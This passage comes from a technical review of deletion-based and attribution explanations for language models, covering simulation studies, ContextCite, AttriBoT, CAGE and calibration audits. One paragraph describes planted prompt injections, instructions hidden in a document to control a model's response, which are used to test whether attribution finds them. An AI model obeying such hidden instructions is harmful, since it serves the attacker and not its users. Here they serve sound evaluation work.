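The correction uses the curves from the first study to predict the rating that readers would give each word. It compares this with the predicted rating for the same shade in a fixed reference context. If the word's rating is higher than the reference rating, the program lightens the word, and if it is lower, the program darkens it. Changing one word alters the ranks of the others, so the program goes through the sentence many times.

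Bars removed the effect of word length. If readers had believed that long words matter more, they should have rated them higher with bars too, so the size of the coloured block is the more likely cause. Schuff and colleagues had also expected bars to remove the effect of a word's rank, but it remained.

The corrected colours did worse, replacing the effect of word length with a different effect about as large. Schuff and colleagues count it as a success that ratings no longer drifted over the session, but the drift hadn't been significant with ordinary colours in this study either.

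Bars look like an easy improvement for someone displaying leave-one-out scores. The distortions are small enough that a reader will rarely mistake a pale word for a dark one, but a display can't rely on readers noticing small differences in shade.

### Can readers predict the model?

A reader can understand what each highlight colour means and still be unable to predict the model's output. Simulation tests measure how well readers make this prediction. In forward simulation, the reader studies some examples with explanations and then predicts the output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, its output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

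A test of what people learn about a model from highlighted words must not let those words reveal the answer. In Nguyen's experiment, workers saw a review with words highlighted and guessed the model's prediction for that same review. Anyone who sees "hilarious" highlighted will guess "positive" without learning anything that applies to another review.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students on inputs other than the explained ones. The students predicted the model's output before and after seeing explanations, so that any improvement would come from the explanations. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so guessing the true label didn't help.

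For film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point from an average of about 63%. The margin of error was 9.6 points, so this result doesn't rule out a useful gain or a loss of similar size. For tables of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points, which was statistically significant.

In one of their examples, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. After a program replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", the prediction became negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so a reader could not have foreseen the change from those numbers. Leave-one-out scores don't measure the effect of replacing words either.

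A smaller experiment in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) found no benefit either. Crowd workers predicted a film-review classifier's output with 68% accuracy when they had LIME explanations and 75% when they had random highlights. With only 30 workers in three groups, the difference wasn't significant.

### Editing a review to fool BERT

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave its 173 participants more to do. They worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, compared with 90% for BERT, so they have few opinions of their own to confuse with the model's. Participants first guessed the prediction, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience it described, and watched the confidence change as they typed. After every two reviews with explanations,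 they saw one without, to test what they had learned.

Two groups got help from a simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. One group saw the linear model's word weights as highlights, and the other saw the same highlights plus a list of the 20 words most typical of each class.

| Help in the training rounds | Correct guesses, all rounds | Fall in BERT's confidence from edits, test rounds |
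|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points |
| Linear model's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 points |
| Weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. The word list clearly improved the edits, and the weights alone probably did, but LIME and integrated gradients didn't.

Participants who saw LIME's highlights followed them, so inattention can't explain LIME's failure. The first word they replaced came from the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review 67% of the time, compared with about 20% if they had chosen at random. But editing highlighted words lowered BERT's confidence less with LIME than with integrated gradients or the linear model's weights.

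It is fair to object that a local explanation like LIME's is meant to describe one review, not to teach people about others. The word list was global, which is probably why it helped. Even so, the people who had it were no better than others at guessing BERT's output. They had learned some words that push the classifier one way or the other, but not how all the words in a review combine to produce the output.

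### A language model as the reader

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares attributions put into words with explanations that models write themselves. The simulation test used GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, as the reader instead of people.

Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The attributions came from a removal method based on Shapley values, and a fixed template turned them into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions when an explanation was included, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

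| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-ranked word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution, fluently rewritten | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Single words did not help GPT-5-mini predict the models' answers, which counts against explanations that score individual words. The model's own step-by-step reasoning helped most. But it isn't clear that GPT-5-mini learned much about the models. The published prompts contain the questions and the first answer but leave out the passage, so any explanation that quotes or describes the passage supplies facts that GPT-5-mini otherwise lacked. In one case, it predicted that a model would date the founding of the "Office of Eastern Medicine" to 1890. After seeing the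 model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions no such office, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

Hong and Roth's own checks support this. When they gave GPT-5-mini a different model's reasoning, it still got 79% to 98% of the gain it got from the right model's reasoning. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

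For Llama 3, the top-ranked sentence gave a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence from the passage, which lends the attribution result some support. But with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, the top-ranked sentence gave a gain of only 3.9 points. And when Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate the answers, adding the template attributions to its training changed its exact matches by at most one point. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether people would benefit in the same way as GPT-5-mini.

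### Rating an explanation's faithfulness

It is much easier to ask people whether an explanation is good. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked this about FeatureSHAP's explanations in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*. FeatureSHAP estimates Shapley values for whole requirements in a prompt or statements in a program. It removes combinations of these parts and measures how similar the language model's new output is to the original.

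The 37 participants came from the researchers' academic network, and about 70% were doctoral or master's students. Each saw three examples of a model writing code from a description and three of a model summarising code. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important to the output. Vitale and colleagues call this rating faithfulness. The median was 4 for both tasks, though one code-generation example got only 3. Usefulness ratings also had a median of 4 for both tasks.

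As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, a reader's rating cannot measure faithfulness, however carefully the reader thinks. Suppose two models write the same summary of a function, one relying on the function's name and the other on the code inside it. If the name is highlighted in both cases, the highlight is correct only for the first model, but the reader sees the same thing both times and has no reason to give different ratings.

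Participants can judge only whether the highlights are plausible. Vitale and colleagues partly concede this when they note that their assessments rest on perception and not on a known account of the model's behaviour. The study also didn't compare these highlights with others, so participants might also have given a 4 to a sensible guess at the important lines made without running the model.

Good ratings also do not show that an explanation helps. Hase and Bansal's students gave LIME the highest average rating of any method on film reviews, 4.8 out of 7, although it barely changed their accuracy. In the counterfactual test, an increase in a text explanation's rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

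The ratings suggest that developers would welcome FeatureSHAP and might trust a model's output more because of it. The ratings don't show whether that added trust would be justified. One participant worried about mistakenly accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to give developers both correct and faulty code, with and without highlights, and count how often they accept each.

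## Deletion-based explanations of large language models

FeatureSHAP has a language model write a new output after every deletion and compares it with the original. Most other recent methods for generated text keep the original output and measure how much less probable it becomes when part of the prompt is missing. This calculation is much like leave-one-out for classifiers, but the features are usually sentences, paragraphs or whole documents.

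### The probability of a fixed answer

The probability of a whole response R is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage s_i, for a question Q and a context C, as

score(s_i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s_i)

Suppose a model receives only three sentences and the question of who plays the lead in *Unfaithful*. It answers "Diane Lane", which counts as two tokens here. The probabilities in this example are invented.

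| Sentence removed | "Diane" | "Lane" | Whole answer | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.891 | −0.115 | |
| *Unfaithful* opened in May 2002. | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.871 | −0.138 | 0.02 |
| Diane Lane plays the lead. | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.294 | −1.224 | 1.11 |
| Lane received an Oscar nomination for the role. | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.842 | −0.173 | 0.06 |

Without "Diane Lane plays the lead", the answer is about a third as probable, because e^1.11 is about 3. As with words, testing N passages one at a time takes N + 1 runs of the model, but each run may have to process a prompt thousands of words long.

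The score adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens of the answer. If a deletion lowers the probability of each of 200 tokens by 1%, the score is 2.0, the same as if the probability of a single token had fallen from 0.90 to 0.12. A passage that slightly affected the wording of a long answer can therefore score as high as one that supplied a crucial fact. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this problem by scoring one statement at a time, given the part of the response that precedes it.

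A low score can also mean that the model learned the answer in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to tell the two cases apart. It sets negative scores to zero, converts the scores to shares of their total, and labels a passage as a source if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. In the example the shares are 0.02, 0.93 and 0.05, so only the sentence about the lead counts as a source. But the largest of k shares can never be below 1/k, so scores of 0.001, 0.003 and 0 would still produce a "source", although the context made almost no difference.

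### A sparse fit to random deletions

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, resembles LIME:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the context, with every selection equally likely.
2. Compute the probability of the original statement and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Repeat this for a fixed number of selections, such as 32.
4. Fit a linear model whose weights are the sentences' scores.

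The fit minimises

Σ_i (y_i − b − Σ_j w_j v_ij)² + λ Σ_j |w_j|

where y_i is the log-odds for selection i, and v_ij is 1 if sentence j is still present and 0 if not. The penalty on the weights hardly matters in LIME, but ContextCite depends on it. One of the published examples has 98 sentences and only 32 deletion patterns, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. The penalty selects a solution in which most weights are zero.

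This is reasonable only if most sentences are irrelevant to the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by counting the sentences whose deletion changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. They usually found only a few, even in long contexts.

ContextCite was tested with two small language models on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. The test measured how far the statement's log-probability fell when the one, three or five top-ranked sentences were removed. With 32 deletion patterns, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. As with words, no method can beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed, so any advantage over it must come from removing several.

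ContextCite's scores also predicted the effects of random deletions well, though the method was fitted to such deletions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that linear models often predict these effects accurately. Adding up the contributions of separate sentences may therefore predict the effect of deleting them together better than adding up those of neighbouring words such as "not" and "bad".

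A more independent test used prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. The researchers planted the instructions themselves, so they knew the right explanation. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

### Cheaper leave-one-out

Liu and colleagues kept the leave-one-out score and looked for ways to approximate it with less computation. They combined several shortcuts for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

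The first shortcut doesn't change the scores, apart from rounding. A model that reads from left to right computes the same internal values for the text before a passage whether or not the passage is deleted, so it can store and reuse them. The next shortcut deletes each paragraph in turn, keeps the paragraphs with the highest scores, and then scores only their sentences, using just those paragraphs as context. For a document with ten paragraphs of five sentences, ordinary leave-one-out runs the model 50 times on 49 sentences, or 2,450 sentences in total. Keeping the top two paragraphs reduces this to 540, with 10 × 45 for scoring the paragraphs and 10 × 9 for scoring the sentences.

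Finally, a smaller model from the same family can calculate the probability of the large model's answer, even if it cannot write that answer itself. The table shows how well each shortcut worked on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages.

| Shortcut | Saving | Agreement with the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing stored values | 1.6 times faster | nearly identical |
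| Scoring paragraphs first | 4.5 times less text in the example above | correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | about 9 times less computation in theory | correlation of 0.94 |
| Model with 1 billion parameters | about 70 times less computation in theory | correlation of 0.88 |

Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out up to 300 times faster, and computing the scores could take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer.

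Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT is as accurate as ContextCite and needs far less computation. But they measured accuracy by whether a method found the passages with unusually high leave-one-out scores. If two passages state the same fact, leave-one-out gives both a low score, so this measure would penalise ContextCite for ranking them higher. ContextCite's own tests remove several passages at once, which favours ContextCite. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern with words. For shortening prompts, *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable when computation is limited, but less accurate than Shapley values.

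The high correlations between large and small models probably arise because any competent model needs the sentence that contains the answer. A small model is therefore good at finding evidence but less reliable for finding faults that only the large model has. When Liu and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model only to select ten passages for the large model to score, it missed 15% of the passages that most influenced the large model. An auditor looking for unusual behaviour might care most about the missed passages.

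### Credit that passes through the reasoning

Scoring a final answer is harder if the model wrote out its reasoning first. Suppose that, in the prompt, Ann has three boxes of four pens each and gives away five pens. The model writes "Ann has 12 pens" and then "She has 7 left". If "Ann has 12 pens" stays in place, deleting the sentence about the boxes hardly affects the probability of "She has 7 left".

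Walker and Ewetz (2025) present a method called CAGE in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. It first uses an existing attribution method to score the direct influence of every earlier sentence, including generated ones, on each generated sentence. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. Finally, it passes each generated sentence's credit back to the sentences that influenced it.

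Suppose "Ann has 12 pens" depends equally on the number of boxes and the number of pens in each. That step gets 0.7 of the credit for the final answer, and the sentence about giving pens away gets 0.3.

| Prompt sentence | Direct credit only | Credit after passing it back |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has three boxes. | 0 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Each box holds four pens. | 0 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| She gives away five pens. | 0.30 | 0.30 |

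If A is the table of direct influences, the total influences are A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹. Each power adds the paths with one more step, and the sum ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods and tested it on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced the highest-ranked prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, one after another, and measured the probability of the original output after each replacement. The next table gives the area under the resulting probability curve, where lower is better, for the attribution method that also replaces sentences with end-of-text tokens.

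| Task | Llama 3 8B, direct only | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct only | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Listing facts | 0.245 | 0.227 | 0.207 | 0.159 |
| Maths problems | 0.285 | 0.221 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

CAGE did better in all 80 of the main deletion comparisons, by an average of 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other two tasks. The comparisons share texts and models, so they aren't independent, but the direction is clear. The similarity between how the test and the method remove sentences can't explain the result, because it would help both versions equally. ContextCite wasn't among the methods tested.

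In a separate test, the researchers inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems. They then measured the proportion of original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. With the same attribution method as in the table, CAGE raised this proportion from 26% to 44% for Llama 3 8B and from 23% to 43% for Qwen 3 8B. By this standard, more than half of the original sentences still received too much or too little credit, but it is debatable whether they should receive equal shares.

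Rescaling distributes exactly one unit of credit for each generated sentence, even if the model wrote that sentence from memory and the prompt barely mattered. The scores also can't identify a sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz report that results got worse without these constraints. The method also keeps the original reasoning fixed. If the sentence about the boxes had been missing, the model would probably have written different reasoning, and only generating a new response would show what answer it led to.

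### An audit of decision models

Decision models are language models that return a probability for each allowed answer in a single run instead of writing text. This makes it practical to test hundreds of deletions. Cheng and colleagues explained a classifier of this kind. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) examined seven decision models and tested explanations on six, which had between 0.4 and 9 billion parameters.

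The explanations covered 60 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 40 artificial notes about emergency patients. The notes mixed clinical signs with filler and sometimes an alarming but irrelevant detail. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question about each text.

LIME and KernelSHAP used 512 deletion patterns per question, plus the full and empty texts, for a total of 1,028 runs for the two questions. A text of nine words has exactly 512 subsets, so longer texts require sampling. On ten texts, KernelSHAP's word rankings for multiple-choice questions from 512 patterns had a correlation of 0.84 with those from 1,024 patterns, so chance still affected the order.

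Delaunay also ran KernelSHAP on log-odds instead of probabilities. Both versions clearly beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness and on how fast confidence fell as words were deleted, but neither was consistently better than the other. The table gives results for one small model, Tev1-0.8B, on multiple-choice questions about e-SNLI. For precision, a word counts as correct if at least two of three annotators highlighted it.

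| Method | Comprehensiveness, deletion | Comprehensiveness, mask token | Sufficiency, deletion | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.277 | 0.591 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.289 | 0.575 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 | 0.260 | 0.565 |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | 0.664 | 0.598 | 0.287 | 0.565 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.528 | 0.216 |

On sufficiency, LIME and the log-odds version did slightly worse than leave-one-out for e-SNLI on both types of question, so the paper isn't quite right to describe the three methods that delete many words as better than leave-one-out in every setting. On the emergency notes, leave-one-out did worse than every method except random rankings.

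One note describes a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and a model gave a 0.987 probability that he needed immediate care. Either sign was enough for this prediction, so no single deletion lowered the probability by as much as 0.01. Leave-one-out ranked "minutes" first and "glasses", from a remark about the patient's reading glasses, third. KernelSHAP gave "slurred" a score of 0.154 and "droop" 0.105, but it also ranked "ambulance" second.

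A test with planted rules confirmed the problem. The question included an instruction to answer "immediate" if the note contained certain code words, such as "velvet". Delaunay explained only answers in which the model had followed the rule, so the words that decided each answer were known.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Either of two words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
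| Any of three words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Both of two words | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The figures are the share of top-ranked words that were code words. There were only 12 to 25 different notes per rule, but the gap between 0.64 and 0.98 is too large to dismiss. When a single word was decisive, leave-one-out worked just as well and took far less computation.

Shapley values identify both code words but don't show whether the model needs one or both. To find out, Delaunay deleted all the other words and ran the model with both code words, with each alone and with neither. From these four outputs, Delaunay calculated a word's leave-one-out score and subtracted its score when added to an empty text. The difference was negative for the redundant "Funny, charming" and positive for "Not bad", and its sign was right in 98% to 100% of cases. In a simulation test, adding such signs to the explanations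 helped two of four language models predict Tev1-0.8B's answers.

Using mask tokens lowered every method's comprehensiveness score but raised the score for random words from 0.195 to 0.297. Delaunay attributes the lower scores to the model never having seen the mask token in training. If so, masks would also fail the requirement for training-supported removal. The rise for random words supports this explanation because it suggests that masks lower confidence whichever words they replace. The methods' scores may also have fallen partly because their rankings came from deleting words, while the test masked them.

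Leave-one-out agreed best with the words people had highlighted, but it did worst of the real methods on comprehensiveness. The differences in agreement are small and come from one model. Even so, choosing a method by its agreement with people would have meant choosing leave-one-out, which fails when several words support the same answer.

### Which sentences decide a teaching score?

One can also ask a language model which sentences mattered, instead of calculating scores. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compares such answers with SHAP. The texts were transcripts of 15-minute segments of primary school maths lessons, and the models rated the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. The researchers fine-tuned eight BERT-type models and explained their ratings with SHAP. They asked nine larger language models for a rating and, separately, for the numbers of the ten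 most influential sentences. The paper calls these lists rationales, but they contain no written reasons.

The researchers then deleted the selected sentences one at a time. This table shows the total fall in rating after ten deletions, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Who chose the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
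| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model itself | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | the model itself | 0.03 | 0.02 |

These figures don't show that SHAP is substantially more faithful, although Bueno and colleagues conclude that it is. The largest fall came from Qwen's own list, and the average over all models was 0.18 points for SHAP and 0.17 for the language models' lists. The two groups also contain different models, which may react differently to any deletion. Because the figures average rises and falls, a list that correctly includes both good and bad feedback could score close to zero.

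The case for SHAP depends more on two cross-model tests. In the first, deleting SHAP's sentences changed the BERT-type models' ratings much more than deleting the sentences that language models had listed. But SHAP had analysed those BERT-type models, while the lists described other models' ratings. The second test deleted either the sentences on the language models' own lists or those SHAP had chosen for the BERT-type models, and then had the language models rate the transcripts. Deleting SHAP's top sentence often changed the rating sharply, while later deletions changed it little. The study didn't run SHAP on the language models, which would have been a fairer comparison with their own lists. On average, the lists and SHAP's selections shared only one or two of their ten sentences, so they weren't interchangeable.

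The models' ratings were inaccurate. DeBERTa large, the most accurate model, had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as always giving the median rating. A perfectly faithful explanation of its rating would show a teacher which sentences affected it, but little about the quality of the feedback.

### Confidence, and what to do without it

All these methods need a suitable probability, and software can supply a misleading one. The program that Delaunay used to run the decision models returns a separate "confidence" value, which turned out to be a rescaling of the highest probability:

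confidence = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

When the three classes have probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the result is 0.844. An earlier version of the program used another formula, which gives 0.632 for the same probabilities. Neither value is the probability that the answer is correct.

Calculating leave-one-out scores from this field would be a mistake. Suppose deleting "not" changes a two-class prediction from positive with probability 0.9 to negative with probability 0.9. The field is 0.8 both times, so "not" would score zero even though deleting it reversed the prediction. The correct score is 0.8, because the probability of the original class falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

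Delaunay also measured the calibration of two chat models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-8B, using two methods. In one, the model answered with a letter, and the probabilities came from the tokens for the permitted letters. In the other, the model wrote out its probabilities, along with words that supported its answer. The table shows expected calibration error on 300 examples per task. Tev1-4B is a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B, and HANS contains sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words.

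| Model | Probabilities from | e-SNLI | HANS | Emergency notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | tokens | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | written answer | 0.093 | 0.147 | 0.157 |
| Gemma4-8B | tokens | 0.286 | 0.144 | 0.003 |
| Gemma4-8B | written answer | 0.039 | 0.212 | 0.163 |
| Tev1-4B | decision output | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.108 |

Gemma's token probabilities were the best calibrated in the study on one task and the worst on another, so these results don't support a general conclusion about chat models. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of 0.286 to 0.053. Extra training for decisions made Tev1-4B more accurate than Qwen3.5-4B on all three tasks but hardly changed its calibration error.

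The audit measured calibration only on complete texts. Calibration could be much worse on texts with many missing words, as Decker and colleagues found for photographs and tables. The audit also didn't test whether recalibration improves explanations. For language models, the closest result is that MCal changed LIME scores on selected medical questions, but nobody has established that the new scores are more faithful.

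Many commercial interfaces hide token probabilities. The easiest alternative is to ask the model to write them down, but the table shows that these written probabilities are often badly calibrated, and they tend to take only a few values. This is why temperature scaling raised Qwen's error on e-SNLI from 0.093 to 0.144, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.007. In an explanation, such coarse values would probably give many words a score of exactly zero.

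Another option is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. With 100 answers for each version of a text, the standard error of a leave-one-out score can reach 0.07, which is too large to detect a score of 0.02. Counting also works only for short answers, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Longer answers can be compared using FeatureSHAP's method, though this measures changes in wording or meaning, not confidence.

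AttriBoT also suggests that an auditor could use an open model to rank passages by their influence on a closed model's answer, since the open model can calculate the probability of that answer from the text alone. However, the correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 come from models in one family. Before relying on an open model from another developer, an auditor could delete the passages that model ranks highest and check whether the closed model's answer changes.
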